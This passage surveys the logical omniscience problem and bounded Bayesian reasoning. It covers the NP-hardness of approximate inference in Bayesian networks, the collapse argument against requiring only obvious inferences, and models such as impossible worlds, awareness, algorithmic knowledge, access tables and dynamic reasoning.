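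That is still feasible, but detailed evidence is usually far less probable. If an agent observes the whole bottom row of the grid, she sees one of 2^100 possible patterns. Unless a few patterns are much more likely than the rest, she could run the simulation for thousands of years without producing the one she saw. According to the textbook, every possible observation may be improbable in a complicated model, and people often ask because they have observed something unusual, as in medical diagnosis.

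### Dagum and Luby on approximation

Better sampling methods waste fewer samples, but in 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that even approximating conditional probabilities is NP-hard. Huggins distinguishes two kinds of approximation covered by their result. An absolute approximation is within a fixed amount of the true probability, such as 0.01, while a relative approximation is within a fixed factor of it, such as 2.

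A small addition to Cooper's network shows why even a very rough absolute approximation can be hard to find. Take a formula with n simple sentences, of which k assignments make it true. Add a new coin X, and a separate set of n + 10 coins. Let the evidence E be true in just two situations:

- X lands heads and the formula is true;
- X lands tails and all n + 10 of the separate coins land heads.

If X lands heads, E has probability k/2^n. If it lands tails, E has probability 1/2^(n+10). The probability that X landed heads, given E, is therefore k/(k + 1/1024). If the formula cannot be true, k is 0 and so is this probability. If it can be true, k is at least 1 and the probability is above 0.999. Anyone who could estimate this probability to within 0.49 could therefore decide whether the formula can be true. The agent in this example only wants to know whether X almost certainly landed heads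 or certainly didn't.

| Question about an arbitrary network | Exact answer | Within 0.01 | Within a factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How probable is A? | NP-hard | Quick, by sampling | NP-hard |
| How probable is A, given B? | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The upper right entry follows from Cooper's proof, because an estimate within a factor of 2 must distinguish 0 from every positive number, however small. Randomised methods do not help with the NP-hard entries. Dagum and Luby showed that no fast randomised method can reliably approximate conditional probabilities in arbitrary networks, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised solution, which complexity theorists doubt.

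Dagum and Luby also found an important exception, described in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* (1997). They trace the difficulty to conditional probabilities very close to 0. Their randomised algorithm gives a relative approximation in polynomial time if, for each value of a variable, the ratio between its highest and lowest probability across all combinations of its parents' values is never too large. A clause in Cooper's network fails this condition, because its probability of being true jumps from 0 to 1 when one of its sentences becomes true.

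The exception also requires the number of observations to stay small, because a hundred independent and slightly unreliable reports that a clause is true can together be almost as good as certainty. Many networks in practical use, including the medical diagnosis networks Munin and Pathfinder, contain probabilities of zero.

### Are real networks easier?

NP-hardness rules out only a fast algorithm that solves every case, as Kwisthout and de Campos (2015) point out in *Computational Complexity of Bayesian Networks*. Nobody has shown that the networks people need to reason about are among the hard cases. A common reply to Cooper is that real networks are sparse, meaning each variable links directly to only a few others, and that sparse networks are easy.

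The first half of the reply is often true, but the second is false as stated, because the grid is sparse and exact elimination on it is still infeasible. The reply holds only if the network has small treewidth, which is a stricter condition than sparsity and harder to check by looking at a network. Evidence can also make independent variables dependent. A fever may have dozens of possible causes, and once a doctor observes it, evidence for one cause becomes evidence against the others. Jaakkola and Jordan (1999) note that in some models of practical interest, even the best exact methods must sum over sets of variables that are too large.

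Dense networks are sometimes easier to approximate than sparse ones. When a variable has many parents, each with a small influence, their combined effect tends towards a predictable average. *Large Deviation Methods for Approximate Probabilistic Inference* uses this to calculate upper and lower bounds on probabilities in certain two-layer networks where exact calculation is infeasible.

The dispute matters to cognitive scientists, many of whom model perception, language learning and other mental processes as Bayesian calculation. When critics object that these calculations are intractable, a common answer is that the mind only approximates them. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011) argue in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that this answer is insufficient. They accept that minds probably use quick, inexact methods, but deny that inexactness makes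 those methods quick.

One example is the search for the most probable explanation, which is the combination of true and false hypotheses that has the highest probability given some observations. This search is NP-hard. Finding a combination whose probability is close to the highest is also NP-hard, and so is finding one whose probability is at least q, for any fixed q between 0 and 1.

This is consistent with the good answers modellers get from approximate algorithms every day. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij explain that these algorithms are fast and accurate only on some inputs, while the models are meant to cover all of them. A modeller should therefore say which inputs the mind has to deal with and show that the calculation is feasible for those. If the networks have small treewidth, for example, even the exact calculation is feasible, so approximation is unnecessary.

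If modellers accept this, the two sides have little left to disagree about. A theorem about all networks does not establish how hard inference is in any particular agent's network, and calling her inference "approximate" does not explain how she manages it. The open question is which features of a network make approximation feasible. Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, notes that the conditions for quick exact calculation are well known, but that much less is known about approximation. *Inference for Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (2023) says that approximation is feasible for at least one class of networks beyond those with small treewidth, and cites Dagum and Luby's exception.

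### Can a bounded agent be Bayesian?

An agent who stores her beliefs as a Bayesian network has coherent credences in one sense, because the network's tables always determine a single coherent set of probabilities. But the answers she gives may still be incoherent. Suppose she estimates the probability of A as 0.62 from one batch of samples and the probability of not-A as 0.41 from another. These add up to 1.03, so a bookmaker could make a Dutch book against her by selling her bets on both at those prices.

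She could avoid this by using the same batch of samples for every question, since the fractions within a single batch obey the probability axioms. But she would have no answer when the evidence is so rare that none of those samples agrees with it.

Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are Epistemically Rational*, calls the idea that the mind approximates Bayesian rationality "simply mistaken", given a reasonable understanding of approximation. Dagum and Luby's theorem gives this verdict some support. If approximating an answer means reliably coming close to it, no feasible method does so for every network, unless a standard assumption in complexity theory is false. An agent whose networks are all of an easy kind could still approximate Bayesian rationality in this sense.

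Whether she *ought* to be Bayesian is a separate question, and Lopez-Wild's *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* describes a dispute over it between the philosophers Jennifer Carr and David Thorstad. Carr defends ideal standards, partly because she thinks only convention separates limits that excuse an agent, such as a small memory, from those that do not, such as a tendency to delusional reasoning. Thorstad draws the line at cognitive architecture, the capacities of an agent that stay fixed over time, and accepts that what is rational then varies with an agent's abilities.

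Lopez-Wild proposes a position in between. It requires that a computer program could in principle calculate the agent's credences, but does not limit the program's time or memory. This standard is the same for everyone, but it does not help with the grid, because a program with enough time and memory for 2^100 table entries could calculate every probability in it. Thorstad's position fits that case better. An agent who has only a few seconds can reasonably rely on an estimate from 185 samples, even though her tables determine a more exact answer.

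## Why a model cannot require only the obvious inferences

If a bounded agent's credences cannot be fully coherent, one option is to drop the requirement of coherence altogether. Watson could then give the solution to Moriarty's problem a credence of 0.1, and it would make sense for him to read the note. But he could also be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny, which is inexcusable for anyone who understands the word "and". Elga and Rayo show that an agent with a single set of credences cannot meet the natural compromise, which is to respect obvious entailments and be free about the rest.

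### The collapse argument

The argument has four premises:

1. A rational agent's credences respect every obvious entailment: if A obviously entails B, her credence in A is at most as great as her credence in B.
2. Every provable entailment is a chain of obvious ones.
3. The requirement covers the whole chain at once, because it applies to one set of credences at one time.
4. "At most as great as" is transitive: if x ≤ y and y ≤ z, then x ≤ z.
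5. So a rational agent's credences respect every provable entailment.

Many proofs start from several premises, and a line may depend on others far above it, but we can still turn a proof into a chain of sentences. We join all the premises with "and", add one line of the proof at a time, and finally drop everything except the conclusion. For example, we start from "p, and if p then q, and if q then r", add "and q", then add "and r", and end with r alone. Each sentence in this chain obviously entails the next.

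The argument leads back to logical omniscience. Mersenne, for example, would have had to be at least as confident that 2^67 − 1 is composite as he was that the principles of arithmetic behind Cole's multiplication are all true.

Suppose ten obvious steps lead from A₁ to A₁₁, and someone has credence 0.9 in A₁ and 0.4 in A₁₁. Her credence falls by an average of 0.05 per step, so it must fall by at least 0.05 at some step. It may fall by exactly 0.05 each time, or it may stay at 0.9 through A₇ and fall by the whole 0.5 at A₈.

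A bookmaker can exploit any such fall. Suppose her credence is 0.9 in A₁ and 0.85 in A₂. He sells her a ticket for 90 cents that pays $1 if A₁ is true, and buys one from her for 85 cents that pays $1 if A₂ is true. She is now 5 cents down and cannot win it back, because whenever her ticket pays, so does his. He needs only one obvious step to know that he cannot lose, unlike the bookmaker who bet against Mersenne.

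Hacking's 1967 proposal rejects the first premise. According to Skipper and Bjerring, he required agents to respect an entailment, however trivial, only if they recognised it. He still thought people were at fault if a bookmaker no better at logic than they were could make a Dutch book against them. Ellery Eells objected that this excuses anyone who has not noticed an incoherence, however glaring, since a bookmaker at the same level will not have noticed it either.

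### Impossible worlds

In 1975, Hintikka revised his model to let agents leave open impossible worlds, which are descriptions of how things might be that break the laws of logic. Mersenne can then believe that 2^67 − 1 is prime without believing that 6 is odd. But if every description counts as a world, there is one in which it is windy and snowing but not snowing, and an agent may leave that open too. To rule this out, we might require worlds to be closed under trivial consequence, so that whatever follows in one easy step from what is true in a world is also true in it.

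Skipper and Bjerring prove that a world closed under trivial consequence is closed under full consequence. If A entails B, then B can be proved from A in easy steps. If A is true in some world but B is not, some line of the proof must be the first that is not true there. That line follows in one easy step from earlier lines, all of which are true in that world, so the world is not closed under trivial consequence.

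The argument does not depend on worlds or credences. Bjerring and Skipper, in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, apply it directly to beliefs. Anyone who believes the premises of a proof and every trivial consequence of her beliefs also believes the conclusion. Rasmussen (2015), in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic and Logical Omniscience*, applies it to models in which agents know only sentences they are aware of. If an agent is aware of every easy consequence of the sentences she is aware of, she is aware of all their consequences.

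We could instead require only that worlds contain no blatant contradictions. In *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, Bjerring counts a set of sentences as blatantly inconsistent if at most one application of a rule exposes a contradiction in it. He proves that even this weaker requirement excludes every impossible world if worlds are complete, meaning that for each sentence, a world contains either that sentence or its negation.

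Suppose, for example, that a world contains p₀, the ten conditionals from "if p₀ then p₁" to "if p₉ then p₁₀", and not-p₁₀. These twelve sentences are inconsistent, but showing this takes ten applications of modus ponens. If the world is complete, it also contains p₁ or not-p₁, p₂ or not-p₂, and so on. Since it contains p₀ and not-p₁₀, either it contains some sentence together with its negation, or it contains pᵢ and not-pᵢ₊₁ for some i. In the second case, it also contains "if pᵢ then pᵢ₊₁", so one application of modus ponens produces a contradiction.

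Bjerring's general proof, which covers propositional logic, starts from a complete world with no blatant contradictions. We call each simple sentence true if the world contains it and false otherwise. We can then show, working from shorter sentences to longer ones, that every sentence in the world is true on this assignment, so the world is consistent.

Bjerring leaves open the possibility of partial worlds, which are silent about some sentences. A partial world with only the twelve sentences above contains no blatant contradiction, so his theorem doesn't rule it out. But the collapse argument still applies, because the world lacks p₁ and so isn't closed under trivial consequence. Bjerring also doubts that a world so silent that it lacks even "A or not-A" is a genuine possibility for a minimally rational agent, and he does not settle how silent a world may be. He had already concluded in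 *Non-Ideal Epistemic Spaces* (2010) that a satisfactory set of worlds between omniscience and "anything goes" is hard, and perhaps impossible, to find.

### Tolerating a small loss

Even careful reasoners make mistakes, so we might let credence fall by up to 0.05 at each obvious step. The argument then no longer works, because "at most 0.05 greater than" is not transitive, and credences of 0.9 in A₁ and 0.4 in A₁₁ are barely permissible. The losses add up along the chain, much as the uncertainties of premises do in Adams's theorem. After 18 steps, someone who started at 0.9 may have any credence in the conclusion.

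Choosing how much credence an agent may lose at each obvious step is difficult. Suppose that 20 obvious steps lead from something Watson is certain of to the solution of Moriarty's problem, and that he gives the solution a credence of 0.1. His credence falls by 0.9 over 20 steps, so he would count as irrational under any allowance below 0.045 per step. But an allowance of 0.045 also lets him give 0.9 to "it is sunny and windy" and only 0.855 to "it is sunny". If the proof had ten steps and were just as hard to find, the allowance would have to be 0.09.

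We could set a separate allowance for each rule of inference and give the simplest rules none. This would deal with "sunny and windy", but a proof that is hard to find may use only the simplest rules, and Watson would then have to be certain of its conclusion.

### Leaving sentences out

The collapse argument also assumes that the agent has credences in all the sentences along the chain. If she has credences in A₁ and A₁₁ but in none of the sentences between them, she has not disregarded any obvious entailment. She may lack a credence in a sentence because it is too long to read, as sentences soon become when each one repeats every earlier line of a long proof. But length does not explain why she would lack credences in the sentences of a proof that is short and hard to find.

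Daniel Garber proposed in 1983 that an agent's credences should cover only the language of the problem she is working on. As Skipper and Bjerring explain, a seventeenth-century physicist might then have credences about mechanics but not about quantum mechanics. Garber also treated "A entails B" as a simple sentence, so that the physicist could be unsure of it and later learn that it is true. But his restricted language still contains everything we can build from its sentences with "and", "or" and "not". Eells pointed out that some of these combinations are extremely complex logical truths, and that it would be wrong to require credence 1 in them. To avoid this requirement, a model must also leave out most of the combinations, as Gaifman's does by using a limited set of sentences.

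Even a very small set of required inferences can be too demanding. Elga and Rayo credit Sinan Dogramaci with the example of a poker player about to receive a card from a shuffled deck. Her credence is 4/52 that it will be an ace, 13/52 that it will be a heart, and 1/52 that it will be the ace of hearts. Coherence requires her credence in "an ace or a heart" to be 16/52, but by everyday standards a different credence may be reasonable.

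Skipper and Bjerring's more basic objection is that people miss consequences because they have limited resources for reasoning, not because their language is too small. Mersenne could have written down every number in Cole's multiplication. The restriction also makes an agent's rationality depend on which sentences she has considered. If she forms credences in A₂ to A₁₀, her existing credences of 0.9 and 0.4 become irrational. That verdict is fair if she has worked through the proof, but harsh if she came across the sentences in no particular order.

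### More than one state or time

Elga and Rayo reject the premise that an agent has a single set of credences, and give her several sets for different circumstances. She may respect the step from A₁ to A₂ when she attends to those two sentences, and the step from A₂ to A₃ when she attends to those. If A₂ has credence 0.9 in one circumstance and 0.8 in the other, the two steps do not combine into a step from A₁ to A₃. The drawback is that we can no longer ask simply how confident she is of A₂.

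In *The Problem of Rational Knowledge*, Jago (2013) objects to an earlier form of this idea, from David Lewis and Stalnaker, in which a person's beliefs are divided into separate parts, each closed under consequence. He imagines someone who believes the premises of a difficult proof and has written them all on one page. She is considering them together, and may even have joined them with "and", but still does not believe most of what follows. The earlier view implies that the only difficulty was bringing the premises together. Elga and Rayo can avoid this objection because they require an agent to respect only obvious entailments among sentences built directly from those she is attending to.

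Skipper and Bjerring instead have the agent work through the chain over time. They accept the collapse argument, so their model does not require an agent's credences at any one moment to respect even obvious entailments. Her competence is what she can go on to infer, measured by n-entailment. In Bjerring and Skipper's test, someone who believes that it is raining, and that the streets are wet if it is raining, should be able to answer "yes" at once when asked whether the streets are wet. The question prompts her to make the inference, so she need not have believed the answer beforehand. Similarly, she could reach A₁₁ by answering questions about A₂, A₃ and so on in order, but be unable to answer if asked about A₁₁ straight away. The drawback is that, until she starts reasoning, the model allows her to be more confident of "sunny and windy" than of "sunny".

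### Obviousness and the heap

Skipper and Bjerring argue that the vagueness of "obvious" does not affect the argument, which works on any definition that counts single applications of simple rules as obvious. Jago also thinks that applying a theory of vagueness to the phrase "trivial inference" is not enough. His solution depends on a link between trivial inference and vagueness about what a person knows.

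Jago compares the collapse argument with the paradox of the heap. A million grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap, but repeating this leads to the conclusion that a single grain is a heap. In Jago's own example, guests at a party help themselves to sweets. Taking three is not greedy and taking a thousand is, but nobody can say what the smallest number is that would be greedy to take. Similarly, if someone knows the premises of a proof but not its conclusion, there must be a step where her knowledge stops. Jago argues that it is never determinate which step this is, so we can never rightly say that she knows one line and fails to know the next.

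His model uses worlds that can make a sentence true, false or neither. A world is more plausible the longer the shortest proof that exposes a contradiction in it, and only worlds above some cut-off in plausibility count as possibilities for an agent. Suppose that B follows trivially from things the agent determinately knows.

1. Those things are true in all the worlds open to her.
2. None of these worlds makes B false, because a short proof would then expose a contradiction and the world would fall below the cut-off.
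3. So any open world in which B is not true is silent about B.
4. It is indeterminate exactly which worlds are open to her, and one acceptable way of drawing the line excludes the silent ones.
5. If we draw it that way, she knows B. So she does not determinately fail to know B.

This holds wherever we put the cut-off. But on Jago's view, the claim that rational people know every trivial consequence of what they know is still false. He argues that it seems true because we can never properly assert a counterexample.

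This explanation works less well for credences. If someone reports a credence of 0.9 in each sentence up to A₇ and 0.4 in A₈, we can say exactly where she went wrong. A defender of Jago could answer that people's confidence is not that precise, and that a fall of 0.05 at each step might be too small to detect. Kelly also seems to be a clear counterexample, because she never concludes that the bear cub puts her in danger. Jago could reply that she knows implicitly that she is in danger, since his test for implicit belief is whether an attentive and sincere person would say "yes" if asked.

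The comparison with the heap has another limit. Removing grains one at a time, and agreeing each time that a heap remains, leads to the conclusion that one grain is a heap. Nobody can accept that, so the reasoning must contain a mistake. But the conclusion of a proof does follow from its premises, and someone who knows the premises can come to know the conclusion by working through the proof line by line. A defender of ideal standards such as Smithies can also accept the collapse argument as showing that rationality requires omniscience.

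## Models of belief between omniscience and incompetence

The collapse argument shows that if a model requires an agent's state at one time to respect every obvious entailment, it also requires logical omniscience. Logicians and philosophers have therefore modeled the limits of reasoning in other ways. Some models filter what an agent believes, some divide her mind into parts, and some describe how her beliefs grow as she thinks.

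Nora is walking to a museum café. She believes that it is Monday (A), that the museum is closed if it is Monday (A → B), and that the café is closed if the museum is closed (B → C). She has not put these beliefs together, and she does not believe that the café is closed (C), although she could infer it with two applications of modus ponens. Hintikka's original model cannot represent Nora's beliefs, because C is true in every possible world where her three beliefs are true.

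### Impossible worlds

In Hintikka's 1975 model, an agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds open to her, and some of these worlds may be impossible. The model fits Nora if, in one of the worlds open to her, her three beliefs are true but C is not. Skipper and Bjerring distinguish two views of impossible worlds, using labels from Francesco Berto and Mark Jago. On the "Australasian" view, impossible worlds break the laws of classical logic but obey those of some weaker logic, while on the "American" view they need not obey any laws.

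A weaker logic may not help Nora. Intuitionistic logic lacks some classical principles but keeps modus ponens, so she would still have to believe C. Rasmussen describes a logic that drops modus ponens by letting a sentence and its negation be true together. In this logic, "if A then B" means "not-A or B", so it is true in any world where A and not-A are both true, even if B is not.

Nora can now fail to believe C, but for a strange reason. A world that makes "not-B or C" true without C must make not-B true. It must also make both A and "not-A or B" true, so it makes either A and not-A true, or B and not-B. Nora would therefore have to leave open that it both is and isn't Monday, or that the museum both is and isn't closed, but she doesn't. She would also have to believe every conjunction of her beliefs, however long, because "and" still works normally. Skipper and Bjerring object that the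 Australasian view, like Garber's restricted languages, overlooks people's limited resources.

The American view makes Nora easy to describe, because one of her open worlds can contain only her three beliefs. But the same freedom allows someone to believe that it is Monday and raining without believing that it is Monday.

Halpern and Pucella (2007), in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, suggest that a modeller choose which impossible worlds to include by starting from the agent's own rough description of her situation. Suppose Alice wants to know which of k numbers are prime. Her description allows 2^k worlds, one for each combination of answers, although only one of them is possible. A simple test then removes the worlds that are clearly impossible. It might remove those in which 3 is not prime, but it could not establish that 2^24,036,583 − 1 is prime. As Alice calculates, the test becomes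 stronger and removes more worlds. For Mersenne's claims about 2^67 − 1 and 2^257 − 1, she would start with four worlds, and Cole's multiplication would remove two of them.

### Awareness

In 1988 Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed a model without impossible worlds. In their model, the agent has a list of sentences she is aware of, and she believes a sentence if it is on the list and true in all her open worlds. C is true in all of Nora's open worlds, so if she does not believe it, she must be unaware of it.

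Economists often model unawareness by choosing the simple sentences an agent is aware of and making her aware of exactly the sentences built from them. This works well for people who lack a concept. *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience* (Hawke, Özgün and Berto, 2019) uses the example of King William III of England, who might have known that England could avoid war with France, but could not have known that it could avoid nuclear war with France, because he had no concept of nuclear war.

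Nora understands "the café is closed" and believes a conditional that contains it, so she doesn't lack a concept. Rasmussen reports that Fagin and his co-authors showed that if an agent is aware of every part of each sentence she is aware of, her beliefs are closed under modus ponens. Nora is aware of B → C, so under this condition she would be aware of B and C, and would believe both. To describe her, we must let her be aware of the conditional but not of C. "Aware" then means something like "has worked out", and the list of what she is aware of only records the failure we wanted to explain.

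### Algorithmic knowledge

Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi proposed in 1994 modeling what an agent knows by the procedure she uses to find out. The procedure takes a sentence and returns "yes", "no" or "?", and she knows the sentences for which it returns "yes".

Suppose Nora's procedure first checks whether she has stored the sentence. If she hasn't, it tries one application of modus ponens to the sentences she has stored. Given B, it finds A and A → B and returns "yes". Given C, it finds B → C but not B, and returns "?". So Nora counts as believing that the museum is closed but not that the café is.

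Halpern and Pucella recommend this model when we know what the agent can compute. In a standard analysis of secure communication, an eavesdropper can split a message into its parts and decrypt it if he has the key, but he cannot break the code. His procedure searches for a way to extract a given message from those he has intercepted, using only these operations. If we don't know how an eavesdropper works, an awareness model may be more useful. Alice can assign some probability to worlds in which Eve, the eavesdropper, is aware of the message, without knowing how Eve would decrypt it.

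The algorithmic model is less natural for someone who is unsure whether a number is prime. In this model, "Alice knows that n is prime" means that a particular method gives that answer, even if she is not using any method we could describe. Halpern and Pucella prefer impossible worlds in such cases, since Alice seems to leave open both that n is prime and that it is not.

### When these models are equivalent

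Halpern and Pucella start from a known result that impossible worlds, awareness and algorithms can all represent the same states of knowledge. Take any finite list of sentences, and any consistent description of the actual world. Each model can then describe an agent who believes exactly the sentences on the list:

- With impossible worlds, we give her one open world, which makes exactly those sentences true.
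- With awareness, we give her no open worlds, so that every sentence is trivially true in all of them, and make her aware of exactly those sentences.
- With an algorithm, we let the procedure answer "yes" to exactly those sentences.

None of the models imposes any law of belief. For example, an agent who believes "A and B" need not believe A. A model that simply lists the agent's beliefs also allows this, because the list can contain any combination of beliefs.

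The equivalence holds only if we allow agents for whom no genuinely possible world is open. If we instead require at least one such world to be open, everything the agent believes is true in that world, so her beliefs are consistent. Nora meets this requirement, but Mersenne does not, because no possible world makes both his claim and the rest of his arithmetic true. The requirement affects awareness models and impossible-world models but not algorithmic models, whose answers do not depend on worlds.

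The impossible-world and awareness models also differ on whether someone who believes that she believes A must believe A. In the impossible-world model, she must if at least one of her open worlds is possible. In the awareness model, she may not believe A, because she may be aware of A in all her open worlds but unaware of it in the actual one.

The difference becomes much larger when we add probabilities, which must be assigned to at least one open world. In an awareness model, all the open worlds are possible, so an agent's credences are fully coherent. If Nora has credence 1 in each of her three premises, she also has credence 1 in C. Being unaware of a sentence may stop her from believing that her credence in C is 1, but it cannot lower that credence.

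Impossible worlds can lower an agent's credence in a consequence of her premises. Suppose, with invented figures, that Nora has two open worlds. One is possible, makes A, B and C true, and has probability 0.6. The other contains just her three premises and has probability 0.4. Her credence is then 1 in each premise, 0.6 in C and 0 in not-C. The last two add up to only 0.6 because the second world contains neither C nor not-C. If it contained both, they would add up to 1.4. The probabilities of the worlds still add up to 1, but Halpern and Pucella show that her credence in a sentence only has to lie between 0 and 1.

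Impossible-world models can therefore give Watson a low enough credence in Moriarty's solution for reading the note to make sense, whereas awareness models cannot.

### What any knower must know

Hawke and colleagues think these models miss something even about the weakest reasoners. If someone knows that Jones is horrendously late, she knows that Jones is late. She does not have to infer it, and no lapse of attention could leave her knowing only the first. Their "fundamental problem" is to find what the meaning of "knows" guarantees about any agent's knowledge, whatever she can compute, and models that allow any list of known sentences guarantee too little.

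Their solution is to count a sentence's topic as part of its content. "2 + 2 = 4" and "equilateral triangles are equiangular" are true in the same possible worlds but have different topics, so they differ in content. The content of sentence A includes the content of sentence B if B is true in every world where A is true and B's topic is part of A's topic. Knowing "Jones and Smith are late" therefore includes knowing "Jones is late". William's knowledge about war included nothing about nuclear war, even when what he knew entailed something about it.

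Topics do not explain every failure of inference. Jones may know that Mary lives in New York, that Fred lives in Boston, and that Boston is further north, but fail to realise that Mary must travel north to visit Fred. Hawke and colleagues explain this by dividing his knowledge between "frames of mind". An agent knows something if she knows it in at least one frame, but she may never combine what she knows in different frames.

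The theory has to explain Nora's case the same way. If she knew all three premises in one frame, she would also know C there, because C is true wherever the premises are true and its topic is part of theirs. For the same reason, anyone who had the axioms of arithmetic in one frame, and was thinking there about whether 2^67 − 1 is prime, would know that it is composite. Jago's objection applies here, since someone can write all the premises of a hard proof on one page and still not see what follows. Hawke and colleagues deliberately leave computational limits out of their theory, so it can describe the failures these limits cause in real agents only by dividing what the agents know, even when nothing else suggests a division.

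### Access tables

Elga and Rayo introduce their version of fragmentation with a crossword. Two people have to complete an English word that has four blanks before the letters MT. One writes DREA. The other is stumped, although he too knows that "dreamt" is an English word and how to spell it. He could use it in an essay, and he would answer "yes" if asked whether "dreamt" ends in MT.

Elga and Rayo represent such a person with an access table. Each row pairs a type of situation in which he makes a choice with the credences available to him in it. Let D be the proposition that "dreamt" is an English word spelled D-R-E-A-M-T. With invented numbers, part of the second person's table might look like this:

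| Situation | Credence in D |
|---|---|
| Writing an essay that calls for "dreamt" | 0.99 |
| Working on the crossword with "dreamt" in mind | 0.99 |
| Working on the crossword without "dreamt" in mind | 0.02 |

Under their choice rule, he should maximise expected utility using the credences in the row for his current situation. He is in the bottom row, where writing DREA looks like a waste of ink, so leaving the blanks empty is rational. For someone whose table has only one row, the rule is the same as in ordinary decision theory.

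To decide whether the solver knows that "dreamt" is a word, Elga and Rayo compare his behaviour across situations with that of someone who has the belief. If the table as a whole predicts sufficiently similar behaviour, it is appropriate to say that he has it. This solver behaves like someone who knows the word in almost every situation other than facing the puzzle. Rules based on individual rows give worse results. If he were confident of whatever has high credence in *some* row, he would be confident both of D and of its negation. Requiring high credence in *every* row would imply that he is not confident of D, which also seems wrong.

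They explain logical competence in a similar way. The credences in each row are coherent, but they are spread over possible worlds, including some where words such as "or" work differently. A person may therefore be certain that the sentences "A" and "not-A or B" are true without being certain that "B" is. When she attends to certain sentences, she must be certain that "and", "or" and "not" work normally among those sentences. Whatever she learns about logic this way becomes available in every row of her table.

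Suppose Nora is certain of the sentences "A", "not-A or B" and "not-B or C".

1. She attends to "A", "not-A" and "B". "Not-A" must now be false, so she becomes certain of "B".
2. She attends to "B", "not-B" and "C". "Not-B" must now be false, so she becomes certain of "C".

Until she has taken both steps, she may be unsure of "C".

One objection is that this turns logical ignorance into ignorance about language. Elga and Rayo answer with the example of the logician Gottlob Frege, who believed that every concept has an extension, roughly the collection of things it applies to. Bertrand Russell showed that this belief leads to a contradiction, so it is true in no possible world and has credence 0 in every row. Elga and Rayo can still attribute it to Frege because of what he was disposed to say and infer. They argue that the behaviour that reveals a mathematical belief is mostly linguistic,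 even though the belief is not about language.

The answer is less convincing for Nora, whose mistake affects where she walks. If her row gives some credence to the café being open only because "or" might have an unusual meaning, that doesn't explain well why she expects coffee. It seems better to say that different premises are available to her in different situations. For example, when planning her work she may remember that it is Monday, but she may remember the museum's opening hours only when someone mentions museums.

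### Choosing what to think about

Elga and Rayo also treat thinking as a choice. One of Moriarty's associates offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a complicated sentence is true. The sentence is a contradiction, but Watson cannot see this at a glance. Suppose his credence in it is 0.2 (an invented figure). Taking the bet immediately has an expected value of 0.2 × £100 − £5 = £15. If he expects a few minutes' thought to show whether the sentence is true, he can wait and bet only if it is, which has an expected value of 0.2 × £95 = £19. He should therefore think first, unless he would pay more than £4 to avoid the effort.

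The same rule applies to each step of his thinking. He can consider a new part of the sentence, return to a part he has already analysed, or think about a happy childhood memory. If he expects only a new part to bring him closer to an answer, and he cares enough about the money, he should consider a new part. Each such step makes a little more logical information available to him, until he works out that the sentence is false and declines the bet.

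But deciding what to think about also takes thought, and deciding whether that decision is worth the effort takes more. Elga and Rayo acknowledge this regress and accept that an agent must at some point pick an option without deliberating further. They use their rule to judge Watson's choices from outside, without assuming that he multiplies probabilities and utilities himself.

### Are the rows more than a list?

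Critics of fragmentation, including Norby and Hoek, have worried that it explains too little. A modeller who can divide situations as finely as she likes can fit a table to any behaviour. If the solver fails on Tuesday and succeeds on Wednesday, the modeller can add a row for each day, but the table then only lists what he did.

Elga and Rayo reply that the rows of a good table must be fine enough to capture as many of the person's rational dispositions as possible, yet coarse enough to describe them systematically. The rows about having "dreamt" in mind do well by this standard because they predict that a hint will help the solver, that he will use the word correctly elsewhere, and that other people will have similar trouble with other words. The rows for Tuesday and Wednesday predict nothing beyond those two days.

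The reply shows that tables can be informative, but it provides no measure of when the balance is right. A table also does not explain why one row lacks the information. Elga and Rayo draw on Cherniak's work on memory to explain this. A person with a large memory cannot search all of it whenever she has to act, so she needs a small short-term store and quick, incomplete methods for finding what is relevant. Different situations will then bring different facts to mind. This gives a modeller some independent grounds for choosing the rows, though Elga and Rayo do not claim that the rows correspond to actual divisions in the brain.

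### Beliefs that grow by reasoning

In dynamic models, Nora has not yet drawn the conclusion. Ho Ngoc Duc, who described the travelling salesman, argues in *Reasoning about Rational, but not Logically Omniscient Agents* that weakening the logic of belief only produces a hierarchy of imaginary agents, each of whom thinks in a fixed pattern. Someone who accepts modus ponens can apply it but need not have done so yet. The usual principle is that an agent who knows A and A → B knows B. Duc replaces it with the principle that she knows B after suitably applying modus ponens.

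Rasmussen reports that Duc's formal system expresses only what is true after *some* reasoning process. It does not record the length of that process, so it cannot distinguish a conclusion two steps away from one a million steps away. Rasmussen's own logic names each rule the agent applies, in order, and specifies the resources it uses. If modus ponens takes Nora two seconds, she can believe C after four. Solaki's logic limits the agent's resources, so it can also describe a Nora who has enough for only one application and gets no further than B.

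Skipper and Bjerring extend the approach to credences, using the American view of impossible worlds. Their central definition is the n-radius of a world. For an impossible world w, this is the set of impossible worlds that contain everything in w and otherwise only sentences that w n-entails. A possible world already contains all its consequences, so its n-radius contains only itself.

Take Nora's impossible world, which contains just her three premises, and suppose that modus ponens is her only rule.

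- Its 0-radius contains only the world itself.
- Its 1-radius also contains the world that results from adding B.
- Its 2-radius also contains the worlds that result from adding C, or both B and C.

Reasoning for n steps replaces each of Nora's open worlds with a member of its n-radius, and the new world keeps the old one's probability. The operator ⟨n⟩ means "after some n-step reasoning" and is true of a result if at least one such replacement produces it. Nora's possible world still has probability 0.6 and her impossible one 0.4, so her credences in B and C are both 0.6 at first. After some one-step reasoning, her credence in B is 1 and her credence in C is still 0.6. After some two-step reasoning, her credence in C is also 1.

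Skipper and Bjerring prove three results of this kind:

- If A n-entails B and her credence in A is x, then after some n-step reasoning her credence in B is at least x.
- If A is provable from no premises in n steps, then after some n-step reasoning she is certain of A.
- If A n-entails B, then after some n-step reasoning her conditional credence in B given A is 1.

The last result needs a new definition of conditional credence. The usual one divides P(A and B) by P(B), but an impossible world may contain A and B without containing "A and B". Skipper and Bjerring therefore define the credence in A given B as the share of the B-worlds' total probability that belongs to worlds that also contain A.

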